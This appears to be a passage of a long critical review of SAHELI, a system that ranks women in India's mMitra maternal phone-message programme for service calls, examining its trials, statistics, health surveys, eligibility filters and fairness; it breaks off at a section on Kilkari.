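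The no-call group had 1,765 drops. The decision-focused group had 560 fewer (about 31%, p = 0.024), and the two-stage group had 181 fewer (10%, p = 0.48). The deployed system used two-stage learning at the time, and this was the third trial in a row in which that approach showed no significant gain.

In the original paper, decision-focused learning prevented 560 more drops than making no calls, and 379 more than the two-stage method. In their 2026 summary of the project, however, Verma and colleagues describe the 560 as "compared to the TS group", meaning the two-stage group.

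Even that gap could be partly luck. Only one method showed a statistically significant improvement over no calls, but this doesn't show that the two methods differ. A rough calculation from the published coefficients and p-values gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the direct comparison. ARMMAN is more confident, and its list of research describes the trial as "proving its practical effectiveness".

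The decision-focused group did significantly better on some other measures. Women in that group listened to an average of 17 seconds more per message in the two weeks after a service call than in the two weeks before, compared with 7 seconds more in the two-stage group. But this comparison has the same weakness as the pilot's return rates, because the two models picked different women.

### Comparing like with like

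*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) makes the fairer comparison for this trial, between women who got a call and women in the no-call group whom the same model would have picked.

The results over the original ten weeks were inconclusive. For two-stage learning, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) included zero. For decision-focused learning, the lower end of the interval was around zero.

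One reason is that the trial made so many calls. With 1,800 calls for 3,000 women, 60% of each called group got one, far more than ARMMAN could manage in normal use. The researchers needed that many because the older method of analysis compares whole groups, and the effect of a few calls would have been too small to distinguish from random variation. But making more calls means going further down the list, to women whom a call is less likely to help.

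The early calls did better. Boehmer and colleagues found a significant benefit for women whom the decision-focused model picked in the first week, and the benefit was still significant when they included weeks two through five. The earliest two-stage calls also had a significant benefit after they adjusted for the women's characteristics. They followed the women for 25 weeks instead of ten and found signs that the effects last.

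This is probably the best evidence that the software's top choices were good. It is also encouraging for regular use, when ARMMAN could only call women near the top of the list. The main limitation is that the researchers chose these subgroups after the trial, and their mathematical proofs fully support only the unadjusted first-week result.

### Regular use in 2022

*Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the deployed system by comparing 5,000 women who had registered between February and April 2022 with a hold-out group of the same size that got no service calls. The comparison lasted 12 weeks. The two groups started with the same number of engaged women and had similar backgrounds.

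The SAHELI group had 328 more engagements than the hold-out group and listened for 59,336 seconds (more than 16 hours) longer in total. An earlier paper by Verma and colleagues on the deployment rounds these figures to 300 engagements and 60,000 seconds. The extra listening averages 12 seconds per woman over three months, or about a fifth of a typical message, which lasts about a minute.

Both papers describe this as 46.4% more "content exposure". The percentage is 59,336 seconds as a share of the 127,711-second fall in the hold-out group's listening over the three months, so it doesn't mean that women listened 46.4% longer. The 30.5% reduction in engagement drops is likewise a share of the hold-out group's 1,075 drops. Neither paper gives a significance test for these results.

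About four fifths of the total gain came from the quarter of women who had listened least before the study. In that quarter, women in the SAHELI group increased their listening by 39 seconds more than those in the hold-out group. The women in the hold-out group still listened for 30 seconds longer than before, without getting any calls. People at a low point often recover somewhat by themselves, so before-and-after figures for women who got a call can be very misleading.

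Self-reports are more positive. In the follow-up a year later, 83 of the 134 people who remembered their service call said they or their wives were listening more regularly because of it, and 30 said it hadn't really helped. But more than half of the 306 people the team reached didn't remember the call, and people may be reluctant to tell a charity that its help made no difference.

### How much listening a call bought

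The table below shows the reported reductions alongside two absolute measures: the gain as a share of all the weeks in which women in the group could have been engaged, and the gain per service call.

| Group, compared with no calls | Drops prevented | Reported reduction | Share of all possible weeks | Engaged weeks per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 pilot, enrolment order | 101 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.06 |
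| 2021 pilot, bandit | 622 | 32% | 1.2% | 0.4 |
| 2022 trial, two-stage | 181 | 10% | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 2022 trial, decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 1.9% | 0.3 |
| 2022 regular use | 328 | 30.5% | 0.5% | not reported |

(The share for regular use assumes that the researchers counted engagement weekly, as they did in the trials.)

Even with the better results, health workers made about three calls for each engaged week gained, and a week counts as engaged after little more than 30 seconds of listening. The lasting gain may be larger, because the trials don't include any benefit that came after they ended. A woman who got a call in the last week of the pilot had almost no time to show any benefit. But the pilot's uneven start may have inflated its result of 0.4.

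At 1,000 calls a week, 0.3 to 0.4 engaged weeks per call would mean 300 to 400 extra engaged weeks from each week of calls. That may well be worthwhile if the health workers would make the calls anyway, but it's a small change for a programme that was enrolling about 20,000 women a month.

### How many women it reached

The system also grew more slowly than its builders expected. The first deployment paper reports that SAHELI had reached about 100,000 women, and the later version, submitted in April 2023, reports 130,000. Both forecast a million by the end of 2023.

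The forecast of a million women doesn't fit the enrolment figures in the same papers. At 20,000 new women a month, the total would have been about 290,000 by the end of the year. Reaching a million by then would have taken more than 100,000 a month. The final total was just over 350,000 by summer 2025, which works out at about 9,000 a month.

### Who did the evaluating

The system's developers ran all of these studies. Aparna Taneja of Google and Milind Tambe of Google and Harvard co-wrote every trial report and both reanalyses, although researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon also worked on the reanalyses.

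This is less of a worry for the raw data, because the phone system records listening automatically. But the developers decided how to count drops, what threshold to use for significance and how long to follow the women, and the results depend on these choices. An outside evaluator might well have compared total listening in the pilot and reported no difference.

The team published the two unsuccessful repeats, which many developers wouldn't have done. But the 2026 summary leaves them out of its account of engagement, so someone who reads only the summary would see a successful pilot followed by a successful trial.

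## Did more listening lead to better health?

The case for maximising listening was based on earlier studies of the recorded messages. ARMMAN later surveyed mothers twice, in 2023 and 2024, to find out whether the calls themselves changed what women knew and did.

### What the messages achieved on their own

*Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2020) reports the main trial of the messages. In 2015, fieldworkers visited more than 23,500 homes in two Mumbai wards and enrolled 2,016 pregnant women. Of every four women, the first three got the messages and the fourth didn't. The trial was only "pseudo-randomised", because a fieldworker could tell which group the next woman would join. At the start, women in the message group were more likely to own a phone, have a job and have a literate husband.

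After the births, the researchers compared 22 health practices. Women who got the messages did significantly better on four: having a tetanus injection, seeing a doctor about bleeding, saving money for the delivery and giving birth in hospital. They did significantly worse on resting during pregnancy and on having a skilled attendant at a home birth. The groups did not differ significantly on the other 16, which included taking iron and calcium tablets.

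The trial's main target was anaemia. The researchers planned to copy each woman's haemoglobin level from her health card, but only 24% of the cards in the control group and 34% in the message group had one, so they couldn't assess anaemia. The women's own reports may also be unreliable. More than 67% of the women said they had taken calcium during pregnancy, but no card recorded anyone providing or prescribing it. The cards were clearly incomplete, though some women may also have given the answer they thought was right.

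*The Impact of an mHealth Voice Message Service (mMitra) on Infant Care* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2019) reports the same trial's results on infant care. The messages more than doubled a woman's odds of knowing that a newborn should weigh over 2.5 kg. The odds that her own baby weighed at least that much were 33% higher, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.064). ARMMAN fairly describes it as "a positive trend in birth weight".

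Both analyses left out 229 women who should have received the messages but said they never had. These women may have had less control over the family phone or less interest in the programme. The researchers could not find and remove similar women from the control group, so the messages probably look slightly more effective than they were.

The trial found better practices in a few areas, but no significant change in either of the health outcomes it could measure, birth weight and malnutrition at age one. Dasgupta and colleagues cite it, along with a 2016 conference abstract, as evidence that regular listening improved health outcomes for mothers and babies, but the trial doesn't show that.

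A larger, properly randomised trial of Kilkari, the national message service, also had mixed results. LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, enrolled 5,095 women in Madhya Pradesh. The messages had no detectable effect on the main outcome, exclusive breastfeeding, even after the researchers adjusted for how much women had listened. But use of modern reversible contraceptives was 3.7 percentage points higher, and slightly more babies had their ten-week vaccinations.

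### Why a call's extra listening may do less

These trials compare a full course of messages with none, which is a much larger difference than a service call makes. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 60,464 women in which selection for a call added an average of 7.4 seconds of listening per message over the next 12 messages, or about 89 seconds in total.

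For comparison, the 884 women in another mMitra study listened for an average of 84 minutes. If the benefit rose in proportion to listening, 89 seconds would bring less than 2% of the benefit of the programme. (The gain may have lasted beyond 12 messages, which would raise this figure.)

The health benefit may not be proportional to the amount of listening. A woman who has stopped listening might have missed the most important advice and have a lot to gain from hearing it.

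That other study, *Mobile Health for Postpartum Contraception Knowledge in India (mMitra)* (Chandrasekar, Slaymaker and colleagues, 2026), examined whether women who listened for longer knew more about contraception. Overall, it found no association. Women who could name a highly effective method had listened for an average of 123 minutes, compared with 120 for women who couldn't. Among women with poor access to a phone, each extra minute was associated with 1.2% higher odds of knowing such a method, but there was no such association among women with good access.

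This is weak evidence because 77% of the women dropped out before the follow-up survey and nobody randomised how much they listened. But it does not support the assumption in SAHELI's objective that listening is worth the same to everyone.

### The 2023 survey

The 60,464-woman trial was also ARMMAN's first attempt to measure how the calls affected women's knowledge and behaviour. Health workers made about 1,000 calls a week from November 2022 to February 2023. In autumn 2023, ARMMAN surveyed women who had since given birth and who had little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own. It tried to reach 6,448 women, and 3,376 answered.

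The researchers paired each woman who had taken a service call with a similar woman from the control group. For the main analysis they kept only the 218 pairs in which the called woman's listening had risen relative to other women's. They didn't require any rise from the control woman. This favours the calls, since a woman may listen more because she has become more interested in her health or got her own phone, and either could also improve her answers.

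Even so, the difference in total score wasn't significant (p = 0.13), and it was smaller when the researchers included all the pairs. The most striking single result was on how a baby responds when its mother smiles or talks to it, where the women who were called did better (p = 0.002).

### From 34,453 women to 1,551

The 2024 trial, the second attempt, included 34,453 women who had registered between October and December 2023. The researchers grouped the women into cohorts by month of registration, then split each cohort into two halves with similar listening habits and stages of pregnancy. Without the inactive women, 19,970 remained.

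Each week from February to April 2024, the software ranked the women in both halves. Health workers phoned the women it selected in one half, and in the other half the researchers only recorded whom it would have selected. Between June and October, interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in tried to survey the women on both lists. They left out anyone who had given birth before the calls, because many questions were about the period after birth.

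| | Called group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the software | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Answered the service call | 3,469 | no call made |
| Gave birth after the calls | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

(Dasgupta and colleagues also mention "about 12000" calls, which doesn't fit these figures. Their weekly totals add up to about 3,500, close to the number of women who answered.)

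The final comparison covers 16% of the women selected in the called group and 19% of those in the control group. Verma and colleagues list some reasons for missing interviews, including unavailable mothers and pregnancy loss. The survey therefore provides little information about the worst outcomes the programme is meant to prevent.

### Comparing women the software would have picked

Like the reanalysis of the 2022 trial, this one compares selected women rather than whole groups, which makes an effect easier to detect. Suppose each half has 10,000 women, the software picks 2,000, and a call raises the share taking calcium from 25% to 30%. Across the whole half, the gain is only one percentage point, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.6. Among the 2,000 women picked, the gain is five points, with a standard error of 1.4, so it is more than twice as large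 relative to its standard error.

Boehmer and colleagues worked out the statistics for this comparison, which estimates the effect of a call as

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{\substack{\text{picked in}\\ \text{called group}}} y_i \;-\; \sum_{\substack{\text{would have been}\\ \text{picked in control group}}} y_i\right).$$

$K$ is the number of women picked in each group, and $y_i$ is woman $i$'s outcome, such as 1 if she takes calcium and 0 if she doesn't.

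Standard tests treat each woman's result as independent of everyone else's, but here a woman gets a call only if she ranks high enough, which depends on the other women's scores. Boehmer and colleagues showed that the margins of error are still right in large groups when all the calls go out at once. In their simulations, the margins were about a third as wide as those from comparing whole groups. Their proofs don't cover calls spread over several weeks, as in this trial, but simulations suggested that the method still works.

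Another problem was that women who answer surveys aren't a random sample, so Dasgupta and colleagues matched each called woman who took part in the survey with a control-group woman from her cohort whose Whittle index was within 0.01 of hers. They argue that the index already reflects the background and listening habits that matter.

That is only partly true. Two women with the same index may still differ in whether they take supplements or answer calls from strangers.

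### Three results from 22 questions

The calls did raise listening. Over the following eight weeks it rose by 3.6% in the called group and fell by 8.5% in the control group. Dasgupta and colleagues then highlight three survey results from the first two cohorts, describing all three as statistically significant:

| | Control group | Called group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
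| Taking iron after the birth | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Baby's weight at birth was 2.5 kg or more | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

The scores are shares of women, so about six more women in every hundred were taking calcium. The paper also presents this as a 28% improvement. The iron result is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The bigger problem is the number of questions. The published tables list 22, though the text gives 23. If the calls had no effect and the questions were independent, there would still be a 68% chance that at least one of the 22 had a p-value below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. That lowers it to about 0.0023, and none of the results is below that.

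Verma and colleagues describe the study as focusing on iron and calcium after birth. If the team had planned only those two tests, the significance threshold would be 0.025, and neither result would meet it.

Bonferroni is a strict test, and failing it doesn't show that the calls had no effect. The called group scored higher on 15 of the 22 questions, which is mildly encouraging. But a good result on a single question may not hold up in another survey. The 2024 survey asked almost the same question that had produced the best result in 2023, about how a three-month-old reacts when its mother talks to it, and the difference was small and not significant (p = 0.41).

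It is also hard to attribute the supplement results to the messages. Women who were called were about as likely as the others to say that they listened to mMitra regularly (0.728, compared with 0.713). They were no better at naming the pill that strengthens bones, and slightly worse at naming the one that prevents anaemia. In Murthy and colleagues' trial, the full course of messages had no significant effect on calcium use in pregnancy, so it would be surprising if a modest rise in listening had a large effect after birth.

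The supplement answers are also self-reported. The interviewers didn't know who had received a call, but the women did. A woman who remembered a friendly call from ARMMAN may have been more eager to tell its interviewer that she was following the advice.

### Who answered the phone

The called group in the final comparison includes only women who answered the health worker. The control group also includes women who wouldn't have answered, because nobody tested whether they would. Women who answer may be better organised, have more control over the phone or care more about the programme, and women with any of these traits could also be more likely to take supplements.

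This is unlikely to explain the whole calcium result. If 23% of the surveyed control women wouldn't have answered, the same share as in the called group, this would account for the entire gap only if about 3% of them were taking calcium, compared with 31% of the rest. The real share who wouldn't have answered was probably below 23%, because everyone surveyed had answered at least one call from ARMMAN.

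But a much smaller difference would make the gain from the calls statistically insignificant. If 19% of the women who wouldn't have answered took calcium, compared with 26% of those who would have, the gain would shrink from 6.2 percentage points to 4.6.

Dasgupta and colleagues excluded women who didn't answer because a call that never happened can't help anyone, and including them would dilute the result. They give this as one reason why the 2023 survey was inconclusive. (The report on that survey says that its matched pairs also used only women who had picked up.)

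The researchers could correct for the dilution without making the groups unequal by surveying all the selected women in both groups, then dividing the difference between the groups by the share who answered the call. If the difference were a four-point increase in calcium use and 77% had answered, the estimated effect of an answered call would be 4 ÷ 0.77, or about 5.2 points. Boehmer and colleagues' method also compares everyone selected, so their proofs don't cover a comparison that drops the women who didn't answer.

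### Knowing a baby's weight, or having a heavier baby

The birth-weight result has the lowest p-value, and Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a gain in knowledge. They argue that a mother who knows her baby's weight has followed an important sign of its health and can help health workers monitor the child.

However, when the survey asked separately whether mothers knew the weight, almost all said yes (99.1% in the control group and 99.3% in the called group). The significant result came from asking what the weight was and counting only answers of 2.5 kg or more as correct, so a mother who accurately reported that her baby weighed 2.3 kg would have been marked wrong.

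If the mothers' answers were accurate, the share of babies born under 2.5 kg fell from 23.4% to 16.4% after one phone call partway through pregnancy. That drop of almost a third would be a very large improvement in health. The full course of messages had a smaller estimated effect on birth weight, which wasn't statistically significant.

Chance, or a difference in which women answered the phone, seems more likely. Some mothers may also have learned that 2.5 kg was the healthy figure and given it as their answer. Checking the answers against hospital records would help separate these explanations.

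### The third cohort

The three results exclude the women who registered in December 2023, among whom the groups did not differ significantly. If the difference was exactly zero, including them would cut the calcium gain to about four points, with a p-value of roughly 0.09.

Dasgupta and colleagues explain that the third cohort already listened more, even in the control group, so extra listening could add less. They also note that the evidence in the first two cohorts grew stronger as they included later weeks of calls.

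The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results, and cohorts always differ in some way that could explain a disappointing result in one of them. The existing data could be used to test it. If it is correct, the calls in the first two cohorts should have helped women who listened little at first more than those who already listened a lot.

If the explanation is right, it creates a problem for the objective. Calls also raised listening in the third cohort, so the software did what it was built to do, but there was no detectable improvement in knowledge or behaviour.

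### What would show a health effect

In their 2026 summary, Verma and colleagues conclude that "this increased engagement translates directly into statistically significant improvements in maternal health behaviours". They give the three highlighted results but not those for the other 19 questions or the third cohort. The trial supports the weaker claim that women who took a service call reported somewhat more supplement use in two of three cohorts, a difference that may have been due to chance.

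Even a clear improvement in health wouldn't show that more listening caused it. The trial randomised calls, and a call includes a conversation with a health worker, who may encourage a woman to take her tablets or see a doctor. If most of the health benefit comes from that conversation, the women who would benefit most from a call may not be those whose listening would rise the most.

ARMMAN could separate the two by increasing listening without a conversation. It could send messages at a better time of day to a random half of the women, as its researchers have tried with Kilkari, and see whether their health improves too. LeFevre and colleagues' analysis shows how to estimate the effect of listening itself from such an experiment. They used random assignment to the messages to estimate the effect of hearing at least half of the relevant content, which avoids comparing keen listeners with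 reluctant ones.

A convincing study would also need outcomes that don't depend on a mother's memory or wish to please, such as haemoglobin levels and weights from hospital scales. Clinic records alone may not be enough. *The Elusive Path Toward Measuring Health Outcomes* (Mechael, Kaonga and colleagues, 2019) describes how missing entries on health cards undermined the original mMitra trial, even though women had a financial reason to keep the cards. The paper recommends linking phone logs to health data so researchers can see which messages each woman heard and what happened afterwards.

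The study would have to be large, because a single call probably has a small effect. The original trial was designed to detect a fall of ten percentage points in anaemia, from a starting rate of 68.5%. Detecting a fall of two points would require about 8,600 women in each group, before allowing for dropouts. At SAHELI's usual 1,000 calls a week, health workers could phone one group in about nine weeks, but the study would also require blood tests for more than 17,000 women across both groups.

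## Who was left without a call?

Most enrolled women never got a service call because there were far too few calls for everyone. Some women were never on the list. Others were on it, but a rule removed them or they ranked too low to be called.

### Women without a phone of their own

mMitra can only help a woman after a health worker has registered her with a working phone number. Nearly all young women in India use a phone now and then, but many don't have their own. The Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025) reports that 97.2% of urban women aged 15 to 29 had used a mobile phone in the previous three months, while 76.1% owned one. In rural areas, 95.5% had used one and only 56.9% owned one. One personal call in three months was enough to count as use. When people shared a phone, the ministry counted only the person who used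 it most as its owner.

The share of women in India with a phone they use themselves rose from 45.9% in 2015–16 to 53.9% in 2019–21 and 63.6% in 2023–24, according to *NFHS-6 (2023–24)* (Consulate General of India, São Paulo, 2026), a summary of the country's National Family Health Survey.

Counting phones per household hides much of the problem. In an earlier round of the same survey, 92.8% of households had a mobile phone but only 47.8% of women had access to one, according to *Does having a mobile phone matter?*. The women with the least access were also the most disadvantaged in other ways. *Can health information through mobile phones close the divide in health behaviours*, a study of Kilkari, gives these gaps from the 2015 survey, in percentage points:

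| Groups compared | Gap in household phone ownership | Gap in women's access to a phone |
|---|---|---|
| General castes and scheduled tribes | 15.4 | 27.1 |
| Richest and poorest | 21 | 47 |
| Higher education and no schooling | 13.9 | 55.3 |

Scheduled tribes are indigenous communities that India's constitution lists for special protection. These gaps have probably narrowed since 2015, and mMitra works in and around cities, where access is better. But a programme that recruits by phone number leaves out some of the women who most need advice from the start.

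A woman can join a phone-based health programme with someone else's number, but she may then hear very little from it. *Access to and Use of Mobile Phone by Postpartum, Married Women* describes one such pilot in Punjab, in which 27 of 102 women had no phone of their own. Sixteen of the 27 used a phone once a week or less. One woman had given her husband's number, but he was always at work, so she took the first group call on a neighbour's phone.

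Research on these programmes can miss the same women. LeFevre and colleagues admitted women to their Kilkari trial only if they owned a phone or could use one during the day, when the messages were likely to arrive. They also excluded customers of the state-owned phone company because its coverage in the area was poor. Even *Freedom within a cage*, an interview study of how gender norms limit women's phone use in rural Madhya Pradesh, chose mothers who had listened to a moderate or high share of their messages.

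SAHELI's objective gives no reason to look for women who never enrol, because they don't change the total.

### Removed after weeks of silence

The next group had enrolled, but the deployed system never ranked them because it skipped anyone who hadn't listened to anything for six weeks. Verma and colleagues added this filter to avoid wasting calls on wrong numbers and women who weren't pregnant.

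The 2024 trial used a shorter window. A woman had to have answered at least one message in the four weeks before the calls, which Dasgupta and colleagues took as a sign that her number still worked. She also had to have been in the programme for at least three weeks.

Verma and colleagues don't say how many women the six-week filter removed, but the trial gives an idea of the scale. Removing inactive women from the trial cut the total by 42%, from 34,453 to 19,970.

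The layout of the trial's table makes it slightly unclear whether the 19,970 covers both halves of the trial or only one. The calls settle it. Dasgupta and colleagues say that health workers called about 35% of the women, and the weekly totals they give add up to 3,495 calls, which is 35% of half of 19,970. So the figure must cover both halves. If the inactive women were evenly split, the half that was eligible for calls looked like this:

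| Outcome | Women | Share of those registered |
|---|---|---|
| Removed as inactive | about 7,240 | 42% |
| Ranked but not selected | about 5,490 | 32% |
| Selected but didn't answer | 1,026 | 6% |
| Answered a service call | 3,469 | 20% |

More women lost their chance of a call because of inactivity than because of the ranking, although the project's papers are mostly about the ranking. Some of the inactive women must have had dead numbers or left the programme, and a health worker couldn't have reached them anyway, but the trial doesn't show how many there were.

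### What a silent phone can mean

The filter can't distinguish a woman whose listed number is wrong from one whose husband takes the phone to work, because neither listens to any messages. It also can't identify a woman whose messages come at a bad time, one whose mother-in-law answers and hangs up, or one who has lost her pregnancy and can't bear to hear advice about a baby. A health worker might help any of them.

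The software can also remove a woman who listens occasionally. Suppose she has an independent 20% chance of answering a message each week. The chance that she answers nothing in a given six weeks is $0.8^6$, or 26%. Over four weeks it is $0.8^4$, or 41%. A shorter window therefore removes more women like her along with more dead numbers.

Service calls sometimes fix this kind of problem. In Verma and colleagues' follow-up survey, 11 of the 134 people who remembered their call said that changing the time slot had helped them or their wives listen more regularly, and another four said the same about changing the phone number. If a time slot is so bad that a woman never hears a message, she loses the chance of a service call that could change it.

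The filter also works against the ranking, because the Whittle index favours women who will stay away unless someone calls, and these are the women most likely to reach six weeks of silence. Woman A in the first section had a 5% chance of listening again in any week without a call, so once she has lapsed, there is a 74% chance that she won't be engaged in any of the next six weeks. The chance that the filter removes her is a little lower, because even a few seconds of listening would keep her on the list. The programme therefore has limited time to call her, but the index is calculated as if she will always be available.

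The filter has a reasonable defence. Health workers can try each woman up to three times, so a list full of dead numbers would waste a lot of their week. Even among the women who passed the trial's filter, 23% of those selected didn't answer. ARMMAN's staff also knew the programme well and had good reason to think calls to long-silent numbers were rarely worthwhile.

But the programme could have checked. The phone company's log records why each message failed, which might be enough to separate disconnected numbers from phones that ring unanswered. ARMMAN could also have phoned 200 randomly chosen women the filter had removed. This would have used a fifth of one week's calls and shown what share of the removed women a health worker could reach, to within about seven percentage points.

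Poor networks also affected the data used to build the model. During early trials, the team noticed groups of women whose listening suddenly rose or fell sharply, and traced this to events such as network outages. They then excluded from the training data any group whose average engagement, smoothed over three weeks, changed by more than 20% within a week. This is sensible, since an outage doesn't reflect a woman's interest. But if outages are common where some women live, the model learns less about women like them.

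### Low in the ranking

The bandit in the 2021 pilot began by choosing women from only four groups, while calling in order of enrolment reached 20. Mate and colleagues show that its range widened to seven groups in the second week. Women who have just had a call need a break before the next one, so the software gradually moves down the list.

Both methods called the same number of women and left about 80% without a call. Calling in order of enrolment leaves out women who joined later, regardless of their characteristics. The bandit ranks each woman largely by her group, which the software assigns from her registration details, so it leaves out particular kinds of women.

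A woman therefore can't do much to change her rank. If the software puts her in the wrong group when she joins, nothing she does later will move her to the right one. She could easily be misplaced, because the predicted probabilities were far from the real ones.

A few groups had a further disadvantage because the records contained too few of their past calls to estimate how these women respond to a call, which the ranking depends on. The team filled in the missing numbers with a rule of thumb. If the rule underestimates how well a group responds, its women rank low and get no calls, so the team gets no data to correct it. Calling in order of enrolment produces data on a much wider range of women, which made the pilot's enrolment-order group useful later, when Wang and colleagues needed data to train and test their model.

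### Women who wouldn't come back without a call

Mate and colleagues classed 48.12% of the women in the pilot as "non-recoverable". The term only describes what happens when nobody calls a woman, not how she responds to a call, so the figure isn't the share of women the software excluded from calls. Women A and C from the first section are both non-recoverable, yet A ranks first in that example and C last. Many non-recoverable women were probably near the top of the pilot's list.

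Health workers could not have called every non-recoverable woman in any case. If non-recoverable women made up the same share of the bandit group as of the whole pilot, there were about 3,690 of them among the group's 7,668 women. Health workers could call only about 1,530 women in that group, so even if every call had gone to a non-recoverable woman, 58% of the non-recoverable women would not have received one.

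### When the same people keep losing

A simulation in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) shows how unevenly a Whittle ranking can distribute help over a long run. The software helped 10 of 100 simulated people in each of 1,000 rounds, which was enough to help everyone 100 times. Almost half never got any help, while about 30% got it more than 50 times.

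Li and Varakantham ran the simulation to argue for rules that guarantee everyone a minimum number of turns. They worry that someone who gets no help may sink into a state where help makes little difference, which keeps her at the bottom of the list. They point out that this could happen to whole regions or communities.

In the simulation, the planner could help the same person repeatedly, and it received information about a person only when it helped them. SAHELI received data on every woman's listening each week. Its long rest period, later a limit of one call per woman, also forced it to spread the calls out, so no mother could get 50 calls while another got none. The simulation's figure of almost half is therefore a poor guide to how many mothers got no call. That number depended mainly on how many calls were available.

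The feedback that Li and Varakantham describe could still occur through the eligibility filter. A woman who ranks slightly too low for a call this week may continue not listening to the messages, and after six weeks without listening she is off the list. She can get back on it by listening to a message, but a woman who was likely to do that without help would have needed a call less.

### Who the calls favoured

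Among enrolled women, the calls did favour those with less schooling and lower incomes, as ARMMAN wanted. Verma and colleagues compared the women SAHELI selected with everyone enrolled. Women with no formal education made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those selected, so they were about twice as likely as average to be selected. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up around 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those selected.

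The comparison starts from everyone who enrolled, so it includes the effects of both the filter and the ranking. If the filter removed a larger share of women with no schooling than of other women, the ranking more than made up for it.

If health workers called a fifth of all enrolled women, the list would include about 39% of those with no schooling, so most of them would still not get a call. The audit counts the women the software selected, whether or not they answered. Women who share a phone may be less likely to pick up. If they also tend to have less schooling, women with less schooling would make up a smaller share of those who answered than of those selected.

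The health workers who made the calls thought the software was choosing well. The team interviewed them, ran two focus groups and spent about 90 hours watching them work. One health worker said women often forget they have registered by the time they get home, and that the calls now went better because "we know we are targeting those who need this call the most". But health workers saw only the women on their lists, so they could not compare them with the women the filter had removed or the ranking had placed lower.

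### Asking for a call

Women the software did not select still got all the automated messages and could request a service call by placing a missed call. Mate and colleagues stress that the pilot withheld no health information, so these women missed only the extra help.

Few women used the request line, though. Mate and colleagues report that each group in the pilot made a similar number of requests, less than 10% of the number of calls that health workers made to either of the groups they called. Each group of about 7,670 women therefore made fewer than 160 requests in seven weeks, so at most about 2% of the women in a group used the line.

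Perhaps most women had no problem to report. But to request a call, a woman needs a phone, privacy and some memory of having joined. The women the filter removes are probably the least likely to have all three, so the request line is a weak safeguard for them.

### What nobody could check

ARMMAN doesn't record women's caste or religion, so the software couldn't use either one directly. Verma and colleagues explain that these details are sensitive and that the Indian government's principles for responsible AI forbid discrimination based on them.

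Leaving out caste and religion doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the model uses education, income and language, any of which may be related to them. It also means nobody can test whether the calls favoured some castes or religions over others. Wang and colleagues write that ARMMAN's staff examined the mothers the algorithm selected and found no specific bias related to caste or religion, but it is hard to see how they could have ruled it out without the data.

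The large caste gap in women's access to phones is a reason to check whether women from disadvantaged castes were more likely to be left without calls. ARMMAN could check this without giving the information to the software, by asking a random sample of women about caste and religion in a separate, voluntary survey. If a disadvantaged caste made up 25% of the women without calls but only 20% of those with them, a survey of 1,000 women from each group would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

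### The same women, ranked by a different model

Technical choices that seem unrelated to fairness also affect who gets left out. Wang and colleagues changed only the training method in their comparison, but decision-focused learning picked fewer mothers who had already given birth, and there were other differences as well. The comparison was a simulation, so no health worker made calls based on its lists.

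| Women selected for a call | Two-stage learning | Decision-focused learning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered at a hospital | 30% | 53% | below 0.005 |
| Average week of pregnancy | 24.3 | 17.2 | below 0.005 |
| Own phone | 86% | 82% | 0.04 |
| Husband's phone | 12% | 16% | 0.03 |
| Hindi speakers | 53% | 60% | 0.04 |
| Average monthly income (rupees) | 10,560 | 11,190 | 0.20 |

The largest change was in where women had registered. For every 100 calls, decision-focused learning would have moved 23 from women who had registered in the community to women who had registered at a hospital. The women it selected were also about seven weeks earlier in pregnancy on average.

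The differences in phone ownership and language are less certain. Wang and colleagues tested about a dozen characteristics, and a few p-values just below 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Decision-focused learning chose slightly more women who used their husband's phone. If that difference is real, it goes against the worry that better-trained software would select fewer women who depend on someone else's phone.

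Wang and colleagues say that the characteristics that changed have more to do with women's health and don't seem to bear directly on social disadvantage. That is doubtful for phone ownership, and it may be wrong for the place of registration too. A woman who registers at a hospital is already in contact with doctors and nurses. Some of the women who register at home may not be, and a health worker's call could matter more to them. But a woman may also go to hospital early because her pregnancy is difficult. The records don't show which situation is more common, and the objective doesn't take either into account.

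ARMMAN deployed decision-focused learning after Verma and colleagues' audit of education and income. In the simulation, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure, so the calls may well have continued to go disproportionately to poorer and less educated women. Checking would have been easy, because ARMMAN already had the weekly lists and the registration records.

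## What happened when other programmes allocated help by a proxy?

SAHELI's reward counted weeks of listening. Other health programmes have used answered calls, reported pill-taking, vital signs and medical bills as proxies. In some cases, researchers also measured whether patients got better.

| Programme | What was scarce | What the software maximised or predicted | What the programme wanted | What researchers found |
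|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilkari, India | Message attempts, home visits, reminder calls | Answered calls or seconds of listening | Healthier mothers and babies | A gain of 1 to 1.5 answered calls per 100 attempts in a field trial |
| Tuberculosis support, Mumbai | Home visits | Which patients would stop reporting doses | Cured patients | Better forecasts on past records |
| Keheala, Kenya | Support calls | Days on which patients confirm taking their pills | Cured patients | The same confirmation rate with under half the calls, in simulation |
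| Vital-sign monitors, Uganda | Wireless monitors | Vital signs in the normal range | Fewer complications and deaths | Up to four times the benefit of the best simple rule, in simulation |
| Care management, United States | Places in a programme of extra care | Next year's medical spending | Help for the sickest patients | Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to qualify |

### Kilkari: from listening to answered calls

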